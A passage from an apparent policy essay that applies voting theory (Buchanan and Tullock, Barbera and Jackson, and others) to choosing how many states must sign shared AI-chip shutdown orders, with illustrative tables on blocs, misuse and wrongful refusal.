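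Changing the weights can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Petróczy describes the "paradox of redistribution", in which a member loses votes but gains power because the new totals make it critical to more coalitions. Dreyer and Schotter found that a proposed change to the IMF's rules would have this effect on 38 countries. States negotiating over keys would need to compare the coalitions each proposal allows, since comparing percentages could mislead them.

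### A veto for every chamber

A chamber protects its members by letting them block what everyone else wants, so each additional chamber makes refusal more likely. If four chambers each have an independent 10% chance of blocking a justified order, the order fails 34% of the time. With seven chambers, it fails 52% of the time. Small chambers are also easy to influence. In the Seabed Authority's council, a government needs only three partners in one small chamber to stop a decision.

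Chambers would give the nine founders in Forethought's proposal more protection against misuse but would make orders easier to block. Suppose an order needed a majority of the five Five Eyes states and a majority of the four chip-supply states. The Five Eyes states acting together would need three outside partners, rather than the one they would need under a 6-of-9 threshold. But any two chip-supply states could block an order, whereas blocking takes four states at 6-of-9.

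Requiring agreement from any two of three blocs avoids this problem because no bloc has a veto. But this rule needs at least three independent blocs, and this division of the nine founders has only two.

A shutdown order recommended by inspectors could take effect unless a majority of each chamber rejected it, which would keep a single chamber from blocking an urgent shutdown. The Seabed Authority uses a similar default for mining plans. However, two of the four chip-supply states could then keep a rival's data centre closed after a false alarm, even if the other seven founders wanted to reopen it. These orders would therefore need to expire quickly, as the 72-hour stop does.

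## Choosing a number under uncertainty about blocs

When a bloc is large enough, every threshold leaves some risk of misuse or refusal. A designer then has to estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Let U(m) be the chance that a wrongful order gets m signatures, and R(m) the chance that a justified order does not. The best threshold is the one with the smallest expected loss, which is

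w × U(m) + R(m)

The weight w measures how much wrongful use matters compared with wrongful refusal, accounting for both frequency and harm. If wrongful orders come up a tenth as often as justified ones, but carrying out a wrongful order does 20 times as much damage as refusing a justified one, w is 2. Unlike the earlier condition for a workable threshold, this calculation can give little weight to an unlikely coalition.

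### The costs of being outvoted and of failing to agree

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) describes the choice of a voting rule in much the same way. A person choosing a rule weighs external costs, the harm that other people's decisions do to him, against decision costs, the time and bargaining it takes to agree. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because he can block anything that would hurt him. Decision costs rise slowly at first and then very steeply near unanimity, where members can hold out. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

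Decision costs include the value of agreements that never happen, so they correspond fairly well to wrongful refusal. External costs match wrongful use less closely. A state can use a veto to block a harmful order, but not to stop a rival's dangerous project. Buchanan and Tullock count that kind of harm as a cost of having no collective decision, and they point out that some voting rules are worse than having none.

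They also conclude that a group should use stricter rules for decisions that could do more damage, such as taking away property, and can use looser ones when a decision has to treat everyone alike. This suggests a lower threshold for an order that binds every country's chips than for one that names a target. They see nothing special about simple majority unless one of the two cost curves bends sharply at the halfway point.

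Their argument assumes that people choosing a rule don't know who will win later votes. They say it has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable and one of them has a clear advantage at the start. That may well describe the states negotiating over AI.

### The case for simple majority

The best-known argument for simple majority comes from the political scientist Douglas Rae. He considered a person who doesn't yet know which proposals he will support and wants the rule that most often gives him the result he prefers. Taylor proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969) that simple majority is the only rule that does this.

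Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give a much shorter proof. Suppose each voter gets 1 for the outcome he wants and 0 otherwise. In any single vote, the outcome the larger group wants gives the highest total. Simple majority always chooses that outcome, so it also has the highest average, while every other rule sometimes chooses the outcome the smaller group wants.

The proof assumes equal stakes, meaning that each supporter of an order gains as much as each opponent loses. If each supporter gains g and each opponent loses h, the order does more good than harm when more than h/(g + h) of the states support it. This threshold is half when stakes are equal. It rises to three-quarters if each opponent loses three times what each supporter gains, so an order should need seven of nine states. If each supporter gains three times what each opponent loses, the threshold is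 a quarter, and three of nine states are enough.

A threshold of half or less could also let two halves of a group keep reversing each other's decisions, as Barbera and Jackson note. With shared keys, three states could order a stop and three others could order a restart, unless restarting required more signatures.

### Nine states, with and without a bloc

This example uses illustrative probabilities because nobody has measured how often governments would misuse keys. Each of nine states has a 10% chance of signing a wrongful order and a 20% chance of refusing a justified one. The table shows the chance of each failure, first with all nine states independent and then with five of them always acting as one, with the same chances as a single state. Totals assume w = 1, and small differences are due to rounding.

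| Threshold | Independent: wrongful use | Independent: wrongful refusal | Total | Bloc of five: wrongful use | Bloc of five: wrongful refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.000 | 0.225 | 0.147 | 0.005 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.103 | 0.036 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
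| 7 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.005 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.345 |

If states decide independently, the best threshold is 4. This is less than a majority because these states wrongly refuse more often than they wrongly sign. If the chance of each error were 10%, the best threshold would be 5.

The weight w hardly matters when the states are independent. The best threshold rises to 5 once wrongful use counts 2.2 times as much as refusal, and stays there until it counts 80 times as much, when 6 becomes best. The range is wide because replacing one refusal with a signature multiplies the odds that an order is justified by 36. This is the product of two ratios: a state is 8 times as likely to sign a justified order as a wrongful one, and 4.5 times as likely to refuse a wrongful order as a justified one.

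With the bloc, a simple majority threshold (5-of-9) does worse than 3-of-9 or 7-of-9. At 5-of-9, the bloc can approve or block any order alone, so the system makes exactly the bloc's mistakes, misusing the keys 10% of the time and blocking justified orders 20% of the time. At 3-of-9, the bloc can still misuse the keys alone, but any three of the other four states can approve a justified order without it. At 7-of-9, the bloc can still block a justified order, but it needs two other states to join it in misusing the keys, so misuse happens only 0.5% of the time.

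For Buchanan and Tullock, simple majority is special only if one of the cost curves bends sharply there. The bloc does create a sharp bend, but just above a simple majority. Wrongful use barely falls as the number of states required rises from 3 to 5, then drops at 6.

The best threshold therefore jumps as w rises. Moving from 3 to 7 cuts wrongful use by 0.098 and raises wrongful refusal by 0.186, so it is worthwhile once wrongful use counts about 1.9 times as much as refusal. The best threshold is 2 when w is under 0.7, 3 when w is between 0.7 and about 1.9, and 7 from there until w reaches about 25. No value of w makes 4, 5 or 6 the best choice, so a compromise between governments that want 3 and governments that want 7 could be worse than either.

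When the weight w is high, some thresholds are worse than having no system. Without keys, nobody can misuse them, but every justified order fails, so the loss is 1. If w is 10, the loss is 1.07 at 3-of-9 and 1.2 at 5-of-9, but 0.27 at 7-of-9.

The result also depends on how likely the bloc is to sign a wrongful order. If the five states in the bloc had a 20% chance of signing one instead of 10%, 7-of-9 would be slightly better than 3-of-9 even at equal weights, with a loss of 0.232 against 0.239. The evidence on how states vote is much too weak to distinguish 10% from 20%.

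### A bloc that only sometimes acts together

Real allies don't always agree. Suppose that the five act as one with probability c and independently the rest of the time. The best threshold is then:

| Chance that the five act as one | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 | 7 |

A tighter bloc lowers the best threshold if both failures count equally and raises it if wrongful use counts five times as much. If wrongful use counts twice as much (w = 2), the best threshold falls to 3 when the bloc's tightness reaches about 53%, then rises to 7 above about 94%.

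The same table applies when the designer doesn't know whether the bloc exists, because a 50% chance that the five always act together has the same expected loss as a known bloc that acts together half the time. At equal weights, choosing 4 when the bloc exists adds 0.079 to the loss, and choosing 3 when it doesn't adds 0.042. The designer should therefore move from 4 to 3 once the chance of a bloc passes about 35%.

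### Giving the bloc one vote

In the example, five signatures from the bloc are far weaker evidence that an order is justified than four from the independent states, even though five is the higher count. If only the four independent states sign, that result is about 900 times as likely under a justified order as under a wrongful one. If only the five bloc members sign, the result is about 50 times as likely under a wrongful order as under a justified one.

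A rule can use this information by giving the bloc a single vote. The bloc and the four outsiders would then have five votes between them, and an order would need three. Wrongful use would happen 0.9% of the time and wrongful refusal 5.8%, for a total loss of 0.066, less than half the loss at the best simple threshold. If the bloc's five members turned out to be independent and cast their joint vote by majority, the total loss would be about 0.040, still better than 3-of-9.

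Nested keys could implement the rule, but five governments would have to accept sharing one vote. Barbera and Jackson's model doesn't help settle how much weight those governments deserve, because it gives every voter the same weight. *On the Weights of Nations*, a separate paper by Barbera and Jackson, examines weights.

A bloc might also include everyone. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. He argues that a ruler who has captured the court will get a unanimous conviction whatever the evidence, so a single dissent suggests that the judges were free. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time, his formula implies that eight votes to convict are stronger evidence of guilt than nine once the chance of capture exceeds about 1 in 130,000.

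Copying the Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions would not help states, because nine captured governments could submit only eight signatures. But Dewan's argument shows why unanimous approval is less reassuring than it looks when one power could have pressed every key-holder to sign, or when all nine could have relied on the same false report, and no threshold protects against either problem.

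### Doubtful states under unanimity

The calculations so far assume that a state's behaviour doesn't depend on the threshold, but it may. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors whose votes depend on how many must agree, and shows that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely.

With nine states and a 9-of-9 threshold, a government that doubts an order can change the result only if the other eight have signed. If the states' mistakes come from misreading evidence about a danger they all want to stop, those eight signatures would be strong evidence that the order is justified, so the government should ignore its doubts and sign. But if every doubtful government reasons this way, the signatures are very weak evidence.

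In the model's equilibrium, governments that doubt an order sign it just often enough that eight other signatures exactly offset one government's doubt. With the figures above and equal weights, they sign 77% of the time. A rule requiring all nine signatures then approves a wrongful order 12% of the time and fails to approve a justified one 35% of the time. Under a 4-of-9 threshold, no state has a reason to ignore its own evidence, and these rates fall to 0.8% and 0.3%.

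The evidence from people is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put subjects in groups of three or six and gave each some private information. Under unanimity, many voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' verdicts did not match it. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) argues for unanimity by taking account of mistrials and discussion among jurors.

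Governments would certainly talk before signing, and they could resubmit a failed request the next day with better evidence. Many refusals would come from self-interest, which the other signatures would not change. The effect would therefore probably be weaker among states than among jurors, and strongest for small governments with few intelligence sources of their own. Asking each government to record its assessment before it learns who has signed would help keep the signatures informative.

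### Unanimity where nobody can enforce a vote

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) explains why many international bodies require unanimity even though a majority rule usually serves their members better. Nobody can force a government to carry out a decision it voted against. It will comply only if it values the future benefits of cooperation more than what it gains by defecting now. In the paper's main model, a decision also has no effect unless every member carries it out.

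Suppose nine states make a series of such decisions, and each state is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1.5 from each one. The best rule is 6-of-9, which gives each state an average gain of 0.073 per decision. A state on the losing side can avoid losing 1.5 by defecting, which is as much as it expects to gain from about 20 future decisions. It will comply only if it values the next decision at least 95% as much as the current one.

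If states are less patient than that, raising the threshold to 7 or 8 does not help. The losers would still save 1.5 by defecting, and future cooperation would be worth less because fewer decisions would pass. Only unanimity solves the problem, because no state then has to carry out a decision it opposed. The best threshold therefore jumps from 6 to 9. Maggi and Morelli also find that an organisation may need unanimity for high-stakes issues while using a majority for technical ones, as the European Union does.

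Shared keys weaken this argument, because secure chips carry out a valid order even if the losing states object. But those states can still hide chips or leave the agreement. If a state expects to lose often, it has good reason to do either, and the stakes would be about as high as in any international decision.

Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members' preferences are more alike, because members are then outvoted less often. However, they assume that every state has the same chance of being on the winning side. If a bloc of five states always voted together under a 5-of-9 rule, the other four would win only when the bloc happened to agree with them. Cooperation would be worth much less to those four than to the average member, so they might leave even though most members' preferences were alike.

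### Rules that survive a vote to change them

If states can vote to change the threshold, a good rule may not last. Barbera and Jackson call a rule "self-stable" if no alternative rule has enough support to replace it under the current rule. They assume voters know how likely they are to want change, but not how they will vote on each proposal.

In one of their examples, four voters almost never want change and six almost always do. A simple majority is six votes. The six would prefer a threshold of 4 and have exactly enough votes to adopt it, so majority rule would not last. Only thresholds of 7 and 8 would last, and the six can't change those without help.

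A state bloc could do the same thing. If nine states used a 6-of-9 threshold both for orders and for changing the rules, a bloc of five would need one ally to cut the threshold to 5. From then on, it could issue orders and change the rules without an ally.

California had a similar weakness. School bonds needed a two-thirds vote until 2000, when voters lowered the requirement to 55%. That change needed only a simple majority, and it passed with 53.4% in favour.

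Barbera and Jackson's remedy is a separate, higher threshold for changing the rules. Simple majority for ordinary decisions always stays in place if changing it takes unanimity. A two-thirds requirement may not be enough, because in an example with 16 voters, 11 of them, just over two-thirds, want a threshold below a majority. For shared keys, changing the rules should therefore take more signatures than the largest bloc and its likely allies can provide together.

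A threshold can last without being a good one if the states that benefit from it can block its replacement. Barbera and Jackson say that they explain which rules will last and do not judge which are best.

### When a state changes sides

Alliances can shift within a few years, as the 2025 votes on Ukraine suggest, but a threshold stored in chips stays the same. This table starts with the bloc of five and four independent states and shows how one change affects the results at three thresholds. Each cell gives wrongful use first, then wrongful refusal. The threshold stays the same when a tenth state joins.

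| Change | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103, 0.036 | 0.034, 0.201 | 0.005, 0.222 |
| An outsider joins the bloc | 0.101, 0.098 | 0.100, 0.200 | 0.027, 0.206 |
| A member leaves the bloc | 0.108, 0.012 | 0.008, 0.205 | 0.001, 0.246 |
| A tenth state joins, independent | 0.108, 0.012 | 0.041, 0.200 | 0.008, 0.205 |
| A tenth state joins, in the bloc | 0.103, 0.036 | 0.100, 0.200 | 0.034, 0.201 |

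The threshold of 6 is the most fragile because it is just above the size of the bloc. A single new ally gives the bloc control and triples the chance of wrongful use. At 7, the bloc still needs one more signature after gaining an ally. The threshold of 3 never protected against misuse by the bloc, so a new ally hardly affects that risk. But if the ally was one of the four outsiders, wrongful refusal almost triples, because only three states are left to approve an order without the bloc.

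Giving the bloc one of five votes is also vulnerable to realignment. If one outsider secretly joined the bloc, it would have two of the five votes. Wrongful use would rise from 0.9% to 2.8% and wrongful refusal from 5.8% to 10.4%. The total loss would double to 0.132 but would still be lower than at any of the three thresholds in the table.

Writing the threshold as a fraction protects against some changes in membership. If a tenth state joined the existing nine as a member of the bloc, a two-thirds threshold would rise from 6 to 7 (rounded up), and wrongful use would stay at 0.034. A fraction does not help when an existing key-holder changes sides, because the number of members, and therefore the threshold, stays the same.

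### Fixed rules or scheduled reviews

Suppose each of the four states outside the bloc has a 3% chance of joining it each year. The chance that at least one joins is 31% within three years and 70% within ten, so a fixed 6-of-9 threshold would probably give the bloc control within a decade.

A review every three years might reveal that a bloc is growing, but it might come too late. Once the bloc has six members, it can meet a 6-of-9 threshold alone and would oppose any increase. If changing the threshold takes seven signatures, the other three states cannot raise it without signatures from the bloc.

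The treaty could deal with this by requiring that, at each review, the threshold rise from 6 to 7 unless seven states vote to keep it at 6. A bloc of six would then need an outsider's consent to keep its control. If the bloc had grown to six, the increase would cut wrongful use from 0.100 to 0.027 and add less than 0.01 to wrongful refusal. But if all nine states were independent, the increase would raise wrongful refusal from 0.086 to 0.262.

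An organisation whose members are forming a bloc should be able to raise its threshold at a review as well as lower it. In Maggi and Morelli's model, an organisation can move from unanimity to majority rule as it grows, but never has a reason to move back. However, the model assumes that each state's preferences are drawn from the same distribution every time, so alliances never shift, and that members can turn away any candidate that would make them worse off. Neither assumption holds when members are forming a bloc.

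An important advantage of a fixed threshold is that it stops states from choosing the number during a crisis according to who would win that dispute. Dewan argues similarly that, in courts, a rule fixed in advance deters capture better than one judges can set aside in a single case. Reviews of the threshold should therefore take place on set dates, and any change should take effect after the same delay as other rule changes.

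Setting the threshold further above the size of the largest bloc can also make reviews less urgent. With a 7-of-9 threshold, a bloc of five gains control only if two outsiders join it. Under the assumptions above, the chance of that is about 4% within three years and 28% within ten, less than half the risk at 6-of-9. In the original example, 7 also has a lower expected loss than 6 unless wrongful use counts for less than about 0.7 times as much as refusal. States that want a threshold above the bloc's size would usually do better to start at 7 than at 6 and rely on a review.
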